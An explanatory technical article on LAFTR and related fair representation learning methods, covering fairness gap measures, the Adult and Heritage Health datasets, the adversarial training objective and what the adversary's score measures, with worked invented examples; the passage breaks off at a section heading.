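# Fair representation learning with LAFTR: encoders that keep task accuracy while removing information about protected attributes

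## The problem: releasing data that others will use to make predictions

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that re-encodes data about people so that the new version still supports useful predictions but reveals little about a protected characteristic such as sex, age or race. LAFTR, short for Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations, is one such method. Madras, Creager and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018). It trains a neural network called an encoder to turn each person's record into a list of numbers, which the data holder can release in place of the original. The hope is that anyone who then trains an ordinary classifier on these numbers, without considering fairness, will get one that treats two groups of people roughly alike.

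### Owners and users

The setting comes from online advertising. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) starts from a newspaper report about x+1, a tracking network that used browsing history, location and shopping behavior to sort web visitors into 66 groups. Capital One used a visitor's group to decide which credit card to offer. The worry was steering, the illegal practice of guiding minorities toward worse credit offers. From this case, Dwork and colleagues distinguish between a trusted data owner, who holds the records, and a "vendor", or downstream user, who wants to classify people for its own purposes. They don't assume that the vendor is known or trustworthy.

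Madras and colleagues distinguish two kinds of user. The indifferent user wants accurate predictions and does not care whether they are fair. The adversarial user wants to discriminate and will look for whatever in the released data best separates one group from the other. An indifferent user can still do a lot of damage, because a classifier trained only for accuracy will tend to use group membership if it helps to predict the label. But the indifferent user cannot be more unfair than someone who is optimizing for unfairness, so a data owner who can limit the adversarial user's unfairness also limits the indifferent user's.

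*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how to correct a trained classifier instead, by applying a different, possibly randomized, cutoff to each group's scores. This takes little computation and doesn't change the training, but it requires access to the scores, data on the true outcomes, and each person's group at the time of the decision. A data owner who sells to strangers has no access to their classifiers and may not know what they are predicting, but does control the form of the data. Madras and colleagues argue that if that form guarantees fair predictions whatever the user does, nobody has to impose fairness rules on users or rely on their goodwill. Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, calls such an encoding a "fairness bottleneck" because every later prediction has to pass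 through it.

X is a vector of numbers that records what the owner knows about a person. A is the sensitive attribute, which is binary in LAFTR (0 or 1). Y is the true label that a user wants to predict, also 0 or 1, such as whether a borrower repays. The encoder f maps X to another vector, the representation Z, and may also take A as an input. The user trains a classifier g on Z, and its prediction is Ŷ = g(Z). The owner may have labels for one task when training the encoder. A transfer task is a prediction task whose labels were not used in that training.

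The owner could release X unchanged, which gives users the most information but protects nobody. Or the encoder could map every person to the same vector. Edwards and Storkey (2015) note in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* that such a constant representation hides the sensitive attribute perfectly but is useless. LAFTR is a compromise between these extremes. It trains the encoder on competing aims: predict a label, allow reconstruction of X, and defeat an adversary that guesses A.

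### Why deleting the column is not enough

Deleting A from the table and releasing the rest is simpler, but the remaining columns can still reveal A. Suppose a table of 100 men and 100 women has had its sex column deleted but still has a column for family relationship. That column lists sixty of the men as "husband", forty of the women as "wife", and the other sixty women and forty men as "unmarried". Guessing "man" for every husband and "woman" for everyone else is correct for 160 of the 200 people, while coin flips would be correct for about 100.

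Real tables also leak protected attributes through other columns. *adult*, a help page for a widely used set of census records, lists relationship, marital status and occupation alongside sex. If an owner deleted both sex and relationship, the remaining columns would still carry some information about sex, and each deletion also removes something a user might legitimately need.

Dwork and colleagues call this redundant encoding. They argue that in months or years of online activity, group membership may be spread across the whole history. They cite a study of Facebook data in which the sexual preferences of a man's male friends predicted his own, so deleting his own entry would almost surely hide nothing. Redlining, the refusal of financial services to particular neighborhoods, is an older example, in which the address stands in for race or poverty. An indifferent user can discriminate without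 ever looking at A, because the encoding has its effect even if nobody knows it exists. An owner therefore needs to test how well *any* function of the released data can predict A, and checking the columns one at a time is not enough.

### Measuring unfairness: three gaps and a base rate

LAFTR is designed for group fairness, which compares rates between people with A = 0 and people with A = 1. Madras and colleagues use three measures of the difference, each of which is zero when the classifier satisfies the corresponding fairness criterion.

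The demographic parity gap compares how often each group gets a positive prediction:

Δ_DP = | P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) |

The other two take the true label into account. A false positive rate is the share of people with Y = 0 whom the classifier marks positive; a false negative rate is the share of people with Y = 1 whom it marks negative. The equalized odds gap adds up the differences in both:

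Δ_EO = | FPR₀ − FPR₁ | + | FNR₀ − FNR₁ |

where the subscript is the group. It can run from 0 to 2. The equal opportunity gap keeps only one of the two terms. Hardt and colleagues, who introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity, kept the term for Y = 1, on the reasoning that people who would repay a loan should have an equal chance of getting one. Madras and colleagues keep the term for Y = 0, so their gap is

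Δ_EOpp = | FPR₀ − FPR₁ |

They say that the choice depends on the domain and loses no generality. That is right mathematically, since one can always swap the label names. But the choice matters when reading their numbers, because the two versions can differ a lot on a given dataset.

Consider an invented lender with 100 applicants from each group, where Y = 1 means that the person would repay.

| | Group A = 0 | Group A = 1 |
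|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 32 | 12 |
| Would repay, refused | 8 | 8 |
| Would default, approved | 12 | 8 |
| Would default, refused | 48 | 72 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The lender approves 44 of the 100 people in group 0 and 20 of the 100 in group 1, so the demographic parity gap is 0.44 − 0.20 = 0.24. The false positive rates are 12/60 = 0.20 and 8/80 = 0.10, a gap of 0.10. The false negative rates are 8/40 = 0.20 and 8/20 = 0.40, a gap of 0.20. The equalized odds gap is the sum of these two gaps, 0.30. The equal opportunity gap is 0.10 in LAFTR's version and 0.20 in the version of Hardt and colleagues.

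A perfect classifier for the lender would approve exactly the people who would repay. It would make no errors in either group, so the equalized odds and equal opportunity gaps would both be zero. But it would approve 40 people in one group and 20 in the other, a demographic parity gap of 0.20. This equals the base rate gap, the difference between the groups in how often the true label is positive. Whenever base rates differ, a classifier that satisfies demographic parity has to make mistakes, and the minimum error grows with the base rate gap.

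Another weakness of demographic parity is that a user can satisfy it in bad faith, as Dwork and colleagues and Hardt and colleagues both point out. Suppose the lender approves 20 people from each group, choosing good borrowers in group 0 and only future defaulters in group 1. The approval rates match. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, since the lender can later point to group 1's poor repayment record.

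| Invented classifier | Accuracy | Δ_DP | Δ_EO | Δ_EOpp (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's original | 82% | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad faith | 70% | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Hardt and colleagues come close to calling equalized odds a better measure than demographic parity, arguing that a perfect predictor can hardly count as discriminatory when it reports the actual outcome. This argument is strong for loan defaults. It is much weaker where Y records somebody's earlier decision, such as who was hired or promoted, because a perfect predictor then reproduces any bias in that decision and still satisfies equalized odds. Demographic parity does not depend on the labels, which is also convenient for a data owner who does not know which labels users will care about.

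No group measure protects subgroups within a group. Dwork and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who receives people sorted into categories, with HIV-positive and HIV-negative people spread across the categories in equal proportions. Everyone who has AIDS could still be in a single category. The advertiser could refuse that category, losing a few HIV-negative customers, and still satisfy demographic parity with respect to HIV status.

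### The two datasets

Madras and colleagues run their experiments on two tables, Adult and Heritage Health. Adult is a standard benchmark. According to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), Barry Becker extracted it from the 1994 US census database, and it has 48,842 rows and 14 features. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Many researchers drop records with missing values, which leaves 45,222 rows. The sensitive attribute is sex.

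*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) reports that men make up 67.3% of the Adult sample, and that 31.0% of men but only 11.3% of women are in the high-income class. The base rate gap is thus 0.197, almost the same as in the invented loan table, and a perfect income classifier would have a demographic parity gap of that size.

These figures give two baselines for judging accuracy on Adult. About 24.6% of the whole sample has a high income, so a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone is right about 75% of the time. An adversary that answers "man" for everyone guesses the sensitive attribute correctly 67.3% of the time without learning anything from the data.

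LAFTR's version of equal opportunity is also a little odd here, because it treats Y = 0 as the advantaged outcome, and in Adult Y = 0 means a low income. The gap compares how often the classifier wrongly predicts a high income for low-earning men and low-earning women.

The Heritage Health data comes from a prediction contest, the Heritage Health Prize. According to KDnuggets' *Heritage Health Prize final data* (2011), the final release contained tables of members, insurance claims, lab tests, prescriptions and days spent in hospital, and contestants had to predict the days in hospital. Madras and colleagues instead use data on over 60,000 patients to predict whether each patient's Charlson index is zero. The index estimates the risk of death over the next several years based on a patient's illnesses. The sensitive attribute is age, split at 70, with about 74% of patients in the larger group.

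This table suits LAFTR because it contains many other things to predict. Each insurance claim belongs to one of 46 groups of medical conditions, and Madras and colleagues hold back the ten most common as transfer tasks. Between 9% and 60% of patients have a claim in each of these ten groups. But age is an awkward attribute to protect here because it bears directly on illness, so an encoder that removes all information about age is likely to remove some medical information too.

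### From prototypes to adversaries

Dwork and colleagues had already described the problem in terms of a data owner and a data user, but their solution required a measure of how similar any two people are for the task, and it didn't cover people outside the original dataset. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) turned the problem into a learning problem. Their model assigns each person, with some probability, to one of a set of prototypes, which are typical data points. Closer prototypes get higher probabilities. The model is trained to assign members of both groups to each prototype equally often, while keeping the prototypes useful for reconstructing the original record and predicting the label.

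Zemel and colleagues also tested the representation on a new task. They trained the prototypes on Adult with income as the label and sex as the sensitive attribute, then used them to predict age. Accuracy was less than 7% lower than when predicting age directly from the data, and the demographic parity gap was more than 97% smaller. This was encouraging, but it was one task with a linear predictor, and they called it an initial investigation. They also used Heritage Health data, but their figures are not comparable with those for LAFTR because they used 147,473 patients, split age at 65 and took hospital stays as the label. A list of prototype probabilities is also a rather coarse description of a person, and Zemel and colleagues named richer representations as a next step.

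The idea of using an adversary came from domain adaptation, where a classifier learns from labeled examples of one kind, such as film reviews, and has to work on unlabeled examples of another, such as book reviews. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes a network that computes features and feeds them to two classifiers. One predicts the label, and the other, the adversary, predicts which domain the example came from. Training adjusts the features to make the label classifier better and the domain classifier worse. If the features no longer reveal whether a review is about a film or a book, a label classifier trained on film reviews has a good chance of working on book reviews, provided that some single classifier could do well on both.

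Edwards and Storkey saw that a sensitive attribute could take the place of the domain. They combined four networks: an encoder, a decoder that reconstructs the data, a predictor for the label, and an adversary that guesses the sensitive attribute from the representation. This allowed much more flexible representations than prototypes did, and users could train any classifier on the result. They also noted the practical appeal of letting one party make the data fair while another builds the best predictor. They aimed for only one kind of fairness, demographic parity.

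LAFTR keeps this four-part design, which Madras and colleagues credit to Edwards and Storkey. The main change in LAFTR is that it replaces the adversary's cross-entropy score, the standard loss for training classifiers, with a separate score for each of the three gaps. If the adversary is strong enough, each score gives an upper limit on the corresponding gap for every classifier a user could train. Madras and colleagues also tested reuse on the ten held-back medical conditions of Heritage Health, whereas Zemel and colleagues had tried it on a single task.

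## The training objective: classify, reconstruct and defeat an adversary

LAFTR trains an encoder together with three other neural networks that shape it. After training, the data owner keeps only the encoder.

| Network | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder f | X, and optionally A | the representation Z |
| Classifier g | Z | a guess at the label Y |
| Decoder k | Z and A | a reconstruction of X |
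| Adversary h | Z, and for some fairness measures also Y | a guess at A |

Madras and colleagues think of the classifier as a simulated indifferent user, who cares only about accuracy, and of the adversary as a simulated adversarial user, who wants to discriminate. If the classifier does well, real indifferent users should too, and if even the adversary can't tell the groups apart, a real adversarial user has little information to discriminate with. The decoder, which doesn't simulate a user, is there for tasks the owner has not thought of, on the theory that if Z contains enough to rebuild the record, it probably contains what a new task would need.

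### The combined loss

The classifier, decoder and adversary each contribute one term to a single loss:

L = α · L_C(g(Z), Y) + β · L_Dec(k(Z, A), X) + γ · L_Adv(h(Z), A), where Z = f(X, A)

L_C is the classification error. L_Dec is the reconstruction error, such as the squared difference between the original record and the rebuilt one. L_Adv is a score and not an error: it goes up as the adversary guesses better, and it is zero for an adversary that does no better than chance. The owner chooses the weights α, β and γ, none of which is negative. Training then looks for

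min over f, g, k of ( max over h of E[L] )

where E is the average over the data. The encoder, classifier and decoder should make L as small as possible even when they face the adversary that makes it as large as possible.

The sign of the last term can cause confusion because the slides for a conference talk, *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferrable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018), use minus γ instead of plus γ. In the slides, L_Adv is the adversary's error, which the adversary is trained to minimize. Subtracting this error is equivalent to adding a score that the adversary is trained to maximize.

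The weights determine how much of an increase in one loss is acceptable in exchange for a decrease in another. With α = 1 and β = 0, suppose one encoder has a classification error of 0.15 and an adversary score of 0.30, while a second has 0.18 and 0.05. Their total losses are 0.15 + 0.30γ and 0.18 + 0.05γ, which are equal at γ = 0.12. For any larger γ, the second, fairer encoder has the lower total loss despite its higher classification error.

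Only the ratios between the weights matter. If the owner multiplies all three by the same positive number c, the loss becomes cL, and the networks that solve the min-max problem for L also solve it for cL. Weights of 1, 2 and 4 therefore pose the same problem as weights of 0.5, 1 and 2. The owner has two values to choose, β/α and γ/α, or just one, γ/β, if α is zero. Multiplying the loss by c also multiplies its gradients by c, but this barely changes the training steps because LAFTR uses Adam, an optimizer that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size.

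A γ/β ratio that works well for one dataset may not suit another. A squared error summed over 200 columns is usually larger than one summed over 20, so the same ratio can be a much heavier penalty in one dataset than in another.

### One round of training

Nobody can solve the min-max problem exactly for neural networks, so LAFTR alternates between two small steps. Both steps need gradients, the rates at which L changes as each of a network's parameters changes. A hard yes or no has no useful gradient, so during training the classifier and the adversary output a number between 0 and 1. One round goes like this:

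1. Take a batch of 64 records. The encoder computes Z for each of them, the classifier guesses Y, the decoder rebuilds X, and the adversary guesses A.
2. Keep the adversary fixed. Move the parameters of the encoder, classifier and decoder a small step in the direction that lowers L.
3. Keep those three fixed. Move the adversary's parameters a small step in the direction that raises L.

In the descent step, the classifier's parameters affect only L_C and the decoder's affect only L_Dec, so each of these networks simply gets better at its own job. The encoder's parameters, θ_f, affect all three terms:

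∂L/∂θ_f = α · ∂L_C/∂θ_f + β · ∂L_Dec/∂θ_f + γ · ∂L_Adv/∂θ_f

The last part passes through the adversary, whose own parameters don't change in this step. Suppose the third number in Z tends to be higher for men, and the adversary's guess moves toward "man" as this number rises. The descent step then changes the encoder so that the third number is a little lower for men and a little higher for women. The number is now a weaker clue, and the following ascent steps shift the adversary toward whatever other clues remain in Z.

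A common alternative is gradient reversal, which Ganin and colleagues use in their domain-adaptation network. They put an extra layer between the features and the adversary. The layer passes values forward unchanged but multiplies the gradients coming back through it by a negative number. A single descent step on all the networks then improves the adversary's predictions and, as in LAFTR, moves the encoder in the direction that makes them worse. The practical advantage of separate steps is that the owner can give the adversary more of them, say five ascent steps for each descent step. This could help because an encoder can easily defeat an undertrained adversary, and the owner would then underestimate how unfair a hostile user could be. Madras and colleagues, however, took only one step of each kind per batch.

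### The published settings

The encoder, classifier and adversary are tiny networks, each with one hidden layer of 8 units on Adult and 20 on Heritage Health. Z is a vector of the same length as the hidden layer. Madras and colleagues trained the networks with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001 for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. A training set of 30,000 people would require about 470 rounds per epoch, or 470,000 in total.

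"Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations" saves a copy of the encoder every 50 epochs, trains seven new classifiers on each copy, and chooses the copy with the lowest median sum of error and unfairness on validation data. This is sensible because the encoder and the adversary keep reacting to each other, so the last epoch is not necessarily the best. However, the choice depends on how ordinary classifiers behave, not on how much a strong adversary could still learn about the protected attribute.

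The income experiments on Adult used α = 1, β = 0 and values of γ from 0.1 to 4. The transfer experiments on Heritage Health used α = 0, β = 1 and γ = 1. Neither set of reported results therefore comes from a LAFTR encoder trained on all three terms of the loss at once. Madras and colleagues say that setting α to zero was optional in the transfer experiments but worked better.

It is unclear which loss the classifier used. According to the conference version, Madras and colleagues used absolute error in all experiments because training was unstable with other losses. Another version has cross-entropy instead in that sentence, with the same remark about instability, but its appendix still gives absolute error. Creager's 2023 thesis repeats both statements. They are compatible if the main text refers to the classifier that a user later trains on the frozen encoder, and the appendix refers to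 the one used to train the encoder. Absolute error seems more likely for the encoder's training, since the appendix names L_C explicitly and justifies absolute error as the more natural way to relax a yes/no prediction.

Anyone who wants to reproduce the Adult results should probably try both absolute error and cross-entropy as the classification loss. If the classifier outputs 0.01 for a person whose label is 1, the absolute error is 0.99, while the cross-entropy is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. Cross-entropy gives confident mistakes much more weight in the combined loss, so the same γ can result in less fairness. The choice doesn't affect the encoder in the transfer experiments, where α = 0 removes the classification term.

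### What each term keeps and removes

A user wants to predict income from an invented census table with four columns. Education predicts income and, by assumption, has the same distribution for men and women. Occupation predicts income but is also linked to sex. A title column (Mr or Ms) reveals sex and nothing else. Birth month is unrelated to income or sex.

The classification term rewards keeping education and occupation, and also the title if men earn more on average, because sex then helps to predict income. The reconstruction term rewards keeping everything except the title, which the decoder can fill in because it receives A. The adversary's term penalizes keeping the title and occupation but doesn't affect education or birth month. Education should therefore survive, but no term rewards keeping birth month unless β is positive. The terms conflict mainly over occupation, and their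 weights determine how much of it remains.

Setting weights to zero gives some familiar special cases:

| Weights | Effect on the encoder |
|---|---|
| α = 0 | Z favors whatever helps to rebuild the record, whether or not it predicts Y |
| β = 0 | Z has no reason to keep anything that doesn't help to predict Y |
| γ = 0 | An ordinary encoder, which leaks A through titles and occupations |
| α = β = 0 | Mapping everybody to the same vector is optimal |

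Without reconstruction, the objective doesn't reward the encoder for keeping information that is irrelevant to the label. The adversary pushes the encoder to remove such information only if it helps predict the protected attribute A, even weakly. Information unrelated to both, such as birth month, will probably still be lost when a whole record has to fit into eight numbers. Madras and colleagues' claim that the adversary will "stamp out any information not relevant to the label" therefore seems slightly too strong, though the result may be much the same for a user with a new task.

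### Why the decoder receives A

The relationship column from the earlier example, with its sixty husbands, forty wives, and forty men and sixty women who are unmarried, shows why.

If the decoder received only Z, perfect reconstruction would require Z to distinguish husbands from wives, which would reveal the sex of every married person. The reconstruction term would reward keeping this information and the adversary's term would penalize it, even though the owner already has it in another column. When the decoder also receives A, Z only has to record whether a person is married. The decoder turns "married" into "husband" for a man and "wife" for a woman, so reconstruction is still perfect. The adversary then does best by guessing "man" for married people and "woman" for unmarried ones, which is right for 60 + 60 = 120 people, down from 160 with the full column.

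The remaining leak exists because the men in this table are more often married than the women. An encoder that also receives A could remove it by assigning 0 to married men and unmarried women, and 1 to unmarried men and married women. Each group then has sixty 0s and forty 1s, so Z contains no information about sex, and a decoder that knows A can still restore every entry.

This last encoder doesn't help a user predict whether someone is married, because the user gets Z without A. Of the 120 people with a 0, 60 are married and 60 aren't, and the people with a 1 are also split evenly. The reconstruction error measures what someone who knows A could recover from Z, which may be a lot more than a user can recover. This is an extreme case, and a small network may never learn anything like it, but the reconstruction and adversary terms don't rule it out.

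Giving A to the encoder seems to help in practice. In one version of the paper, Madras and colleagues report that they couldn't quite match their Heritage Health results without it. All three fairness objectives then led to nearly the same degenerate solution, a classifier that was fair because it made very few positive predictions. They suspected that age is harder to infer from the medical records than sex is from Adult, where the relationship column often indicates it. An encoder plausibly has trouble correcting for a difference between groups if it can't tell which group a person belongs to. The drawback is that the owner needs to know A for every person whose record it encodes, although the user never does.

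### The same objective in terms of information

Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, restate the owner's problem using mutual information. The mutual information I(Z; A) measures how much Z reduces one's uncertainty about A. It is zero exactly when the two are independent, and for two groups of equal size it is at most one bit. The conditional version I(X; Z | A) measures how much Z reveals about the record X to someone who already knows A. With A for the sensitive attribute, their problem is

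maximize I(X; Z | A) subject to I(Z; A) < ε

where the owner picks the limit ε.

An owner who maximized the plain I(X; Z) would reward the encoder for storing any part of X, including parts that give A away. Conditioning on A removes that reward. A standard identity makes the split exact:

I(Z; X, A) = I(Z; A) + I(X; Z | A)

Everything that Z reveals about a person is either information about A or information that would still be new to someone who knows A. For the relationship column, the amounts in bits are:

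| What Z records | About sex | About the record, for someone who knows sex |
|---|---|---|
| Husband, wife or unmarried | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Married or unmarried | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| The code that swaps 0 and 1 for women | 0 | 0.97 |
| The same value for everyone | 0 | 0 |

The swapped code is the best of the four by this standard, even though a user can learn nothing about marriage from it. The information version of the problem therefore has the same flaw as the reconstruction error.

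Neither quantity is easy to compute for a neural network, and this is where the decoder and the adversary come in. For any decoder that assigns probabilities p to possible records,

I(X; Z | A) ≥ H(X | A) + E[ log p(X | Z, A) ]

H(X | A) is the uncertainty about the record given only A. It depends on the data and not on the encoder, so a better decoder score raises a lower bound on the information that Z retains. If p is a bell curve of fixed width around the decoder's output, log p is a constant minus a multiple of the squared error, so lowering that error raises the bound. The adversary estimates I(Z; A) in a similar way, from how well it predicts A. But a poor adversary underestimates I(Z; A), so a low estimate shows that Z contains little information about A only if the adversary is close to the best possible one.

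A usual way to handle a limit in an optimization problem is to replace it with a price, called a Lagrange multiplier, on the limited quantity. Dropping the classification term and dividing LAFTR's loss by β leaves

L_Dec + (γ/β) · L_Adv

which is a reconstruction error plus a leak with a price of γ/β. Song and colleagues accordingly list LAFTR as an approximation to their own problem with the multiplier fixed at γ/β. They leave out the classification term because they don't assume that the owner has any particular task in mind. This matches the transfer experiments, in which α was zero and the price was 1.

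The match is also rough in other ways. LAFTR's adversary score is not a mutual information, although an optimal adversary's score and I(Z; A) are both zero when Z and A are independent. Madras and colleagues' transfer results also come from the equalized odds adversary, which receives Y. As they explain in their slides, this adversary favors independence between Z and A among people with the same label. If base rates differ, Z can meet that condition and still contain information about A through the label, so I(Z; A) need not be small.

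Song and colleagues' main practical complaint is that the multiplier γ/β is fixed. An owner who sets it to 1 doesn't know how much information about A will remain. To meet a particular limit, the owner has to train encoders at several values of γ/β and measure each one. Song and colleagues instead let the owner set the limit and adjust the multiplier during training. Their limit is easier to explain to a non-specialist, but it relies on the same kind of estimate from an adversary.

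### Four clusters: an example where the aims agree

The three terms conflicted over occupation in the census table, but they don't have to conflict in a small artificial dataset from *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021). Each person is a point x = (x₁, x₂) in the plane. People with A = 0 come from two round clusters centered at (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and people with A = 1 from two centered at (−3, −3) and (3, −3). Each cluster is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The label is 1 if x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and 0 otherwise.

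The raw data almost completely gives A away. Guessing A = 0 whenever x₂ is positive is correct for 99.87% of people, because only 0.13% of a cluster lies more than three standard deviations beyond its center on one side. Balunović and colleagues propose the encoder

z = x if A = 0, and z = −x if A = 1

This moves the cluster at (−3, −3) to (3, 3) and the one at (3, −3) to (−3, 3). The two groups now lie exactly on top of each other, so no adversary, however powerful, can tell them apart better than chance.

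The label can still be predicted because flipping both signs doesn't change whether they match. A classifier that checks whether z₁ and z₂ have the same sign is always right, and even the simple rule "predict 1 if z₁ is positive" is right 99.87% of the time. Reconstruction is also exact, since a decoder that receives A can flip the points of group 1 back.

In this example, the decoder needs A to reconstruct the original point exactly. Suppose the groups are equally large and the decoder receives only z. The original point is then equally likely to be z or −z, so the reconstruction with the smallest expected squared error is always (0, 0). Its average squared error is 20, compared with zero when the decoder also receives A. An encoder trained with a decoder that receives only z could reduce this error only by including information about A in z.

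The encoder barely needs A in this example, because x₂ reveals it. An encoder that flips every point with a negative x₂ also makes the two groups identical, and a decoder that is given A then makes mistakes only for the 0.13% of people whose x₂ has the unusual sign for their group.

So a representation can be accurate, complete and fair at the same time, at least when the two groups have the same base rate, as they do here. But training may not find one. When Balunović and colleagues trained encoders adversarially on these clusters with 100 random seeds, they rarely got one that hid A completely.

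The example also shows why it can matter which labels the owner has. Another encoder could shift group 0 down by 3 and group 1 up by 3. The groups would coincide again, this time around (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and a decoder that knows A could undo the shift. With equal group sizes, the best possible results for four encoders are approximately as follows.

| Encoder | Accuracy on the label | Accuracy on "is x₁ positive?" | Squared error, given A | Adversary's accuracy |
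|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 100% | 100% | 0 | 99.9% |
| Flip | 100% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Shift | 50% | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| Constant | 50% | 50% | 11 | 50% |

The flip and the shift both reconstruct perfectly and hide A from an adversary that sees only Z, but they suit different tasks. After the flip, a user can predict the label but not whether x₁ was positive, and after the shift the reverse is true. With α = 0 and the demographic parity adversary, LAFTR's loss is the same for both encoders, so training could produce either. A positive α makes the loss lower for the flip.

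The equalized odds adversary does so too, even with α = 0, because it receives the label. After the shift, among people with label 1, those with a positive z₁ almost certainly belong to group 0 and those with a negative z₁ to group 1, so this adversary would nearly always guess the group correctly. After the flip, it would still do no better than chance. The owner's choice of training labels can therefore determine which later tasks the representation supports, even when the classifier plays no part in training the encoder.

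## What the adversary's score measures

The adversary's score, L_Adv, is the only fairness term in LAFTR's loss. Madras and colleagues designed it to match a standard distance between the probability distribution of Z among people with A = 0 and the distribution of Z among people with A = 1.

### Test discrepancy and statistical distance

A test μ is any function that answers 0 or 1 for each value of Z. Its test discrepancy is the difference between the groups in how often it answers 1:

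d_μ = | P(μ(Z) = 1 | A = 0) − P(μ(Z) = 1 | A = 1) |

The statistical distance, Δ*, is the largest test discrepancy any test can reach. A user's classifier is a test, and its test discrepancy is its demographic parity gap, so this gap can't exceed Δ*.

In the relationship column from earlier, the test "is this person a husband?" answers yes for 60% of the men and none of the women, a discrepancy of 0.6. The test "is this person unmarried?" has a discrepancy of only 0.2. Nobody needs to try every test, because the best one simply answers 1 for all values of Z that are more common in one particular group. This leads to a formula, which Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, state with an integral for continuous Z:

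Δ* = ½ · Σ | P(z | A = 0) − P(z | A = 1) |, summed over all values z

For the relationship column, Δ* = ½ · (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.6, so no test does better than the husband test. If the two groups are equally large, the best possible adversary guesses A correctly with probability (1 + Δ*)/2, which is 0.8 here and matches the 160 correct guesses out of 200 in the first section.

### The score for demographic parity

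LAFTR computes the adversary's average absolute error within each group and subtracts both averages from 1. The error |h − A| is h for people with A = 0 and 1 − h for people with A = 1, so

L_Adv = 1 − E[h | A = 0] − (1 − E[h | A = 1]) = E[h | A = 1] − E[h | A = 0]

For an adversary that answers 0 or 1, the score equals the test discrepancy, with a minus sign if the adversary has the groups the wrong way round. Swapping the answers makes a negative score positive, so the highest possible score is Δ*. Outputs between 0 and 1 can't beat this, because the score is the sum of h(z) · [P(z | A = 1) − P(z | A = 0)] over all z, which is largest when h is 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 wherever it is negative.

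Madras and colleagues call this a group-normalized loss. Each group contributes one average, so a group of 100 people counts as much as a group of 10,000.

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relates the same quantity to covariance. It proves that the demographic parity gap of any yes/no prediction equals the prediction's absolute covariance with A, divided by the variance of A. This variance depends only on the data, so the adversary with the largest discrepancy is also the one whose answers have the largest absolute covariance with A.

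### The score for equalized odds

The score of the equalized odds adversary, which also receives Y, makes the same comparison separately for each label and adds the results:

L_Adv = ( E[h | A = 1, Y = 0] − E[h | A = 0, Y = 0] ) + ( E[h | A = 1, Y = 1] − E[h | A = 0, Y = 1] )

The maximum is 2. For equal opportunity, LAFTR keeps only the bracket with Y = 0.

The proof in the LAFTR paper starts from a misprinted version of this formula. If E₀₁ stands for the average over people with A = 0 and Y = 1, and so on, the printed score is

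E₀₀[1 − h] + E₁₀[h] + E₁₁[1 − h] + E₁₁[h] − 2

The third average is over the wrong people. The last two averages always add up to 1, whatever the adversary does, so the printed formula reduces to E₁₀[h] − E₀₀[h]. This is the equal opportunity score, and it ignores everybody with Y = 1. The correct version is

E₀₀[1 − h] + E₁₀[h] + E₀₁[1 − h] + E₁₁[h] − 2

which follows from subtracting the average absolute errors in all four combinations of group and label from 2. The last line of the proof has another slip, E₀₁[h] where it should have E₀₁[1 − h]. The steps in between use the right averages, as does the formula that Madras and colleagues give for training, so the misprints don't affect the result.

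The bad-faith lender from the first section shows why the adversary needs Y. Suppose Z is a single bit that is 1 for the people this lender approves. It is 1 for 20 of the 100 people in each group, so the demographic parity adversary can't score above 0. But among people who would repay, Z is 1 for half of group 0 and none of group 1. Among people who would default, it is 1 for none of group 0 and a quarter of group 1.

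When Z = 1, an adversary that receives Y can predict group 0 for good borrowers and group 1 for defaulters. Its score is 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75, the lender's full equalized odds gap. Without Y, it must use the same rule for everyone, so its best score is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25.

### The cross-entropy alternative

Edwards and Storkey train their adversary to minimize cross-entropy:

L_CE = −E[ A · log h(Z) + (1 − A) · log(1 − h(Z)) ]

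Unlike LAFTR's loss, this uses a logarithm instead of the absolute error and averages over the whole dataset, so the larger group has more weight.

Edwards and Storkey's theory for their method weights the groups equally. It uses the H-divergence, which is twice the largest test discrepancy within a chosen set of classifiers, and they prove that the demographic parity gap is at most half the H-divergence. Their proof assumes that the groups are the same size. Two thirds of the people in Adult are men, so the loss they train with on that dataset is not quite the quantity in their theory.

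Madras and colleagues argue that cross-entropy can mislead the adversary when one group is much larger. In their example, Z is a single bit with these joint probabilities:

| | A = 0 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Z = 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Only 5% of people have A = 1. An adversary that minimizes cross-entropy outputs the true probability that A = 1 given Z, which is 0.03/0.95 = 0.032 for Z = 0 and 0.02/0.05 = 0.40 for Z = 1. Both are below 0.5, so rounding them gives A = 0 for everybody and a test discrepancy of 0. But Z does reveal something about A, because Z = 1 for 40% of people with A = 1 and only 3.2% of people with A = 0, a statistical distance of 0.368. An adversary trained on LAFTR's score would detect this difference by predicting A = Z.

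Plain accuracy is misleading here too, because always giving the same answer is right for 95% of people, while answering A = Z is right for only 94%.

### Does the example show that cross-entropy fails?

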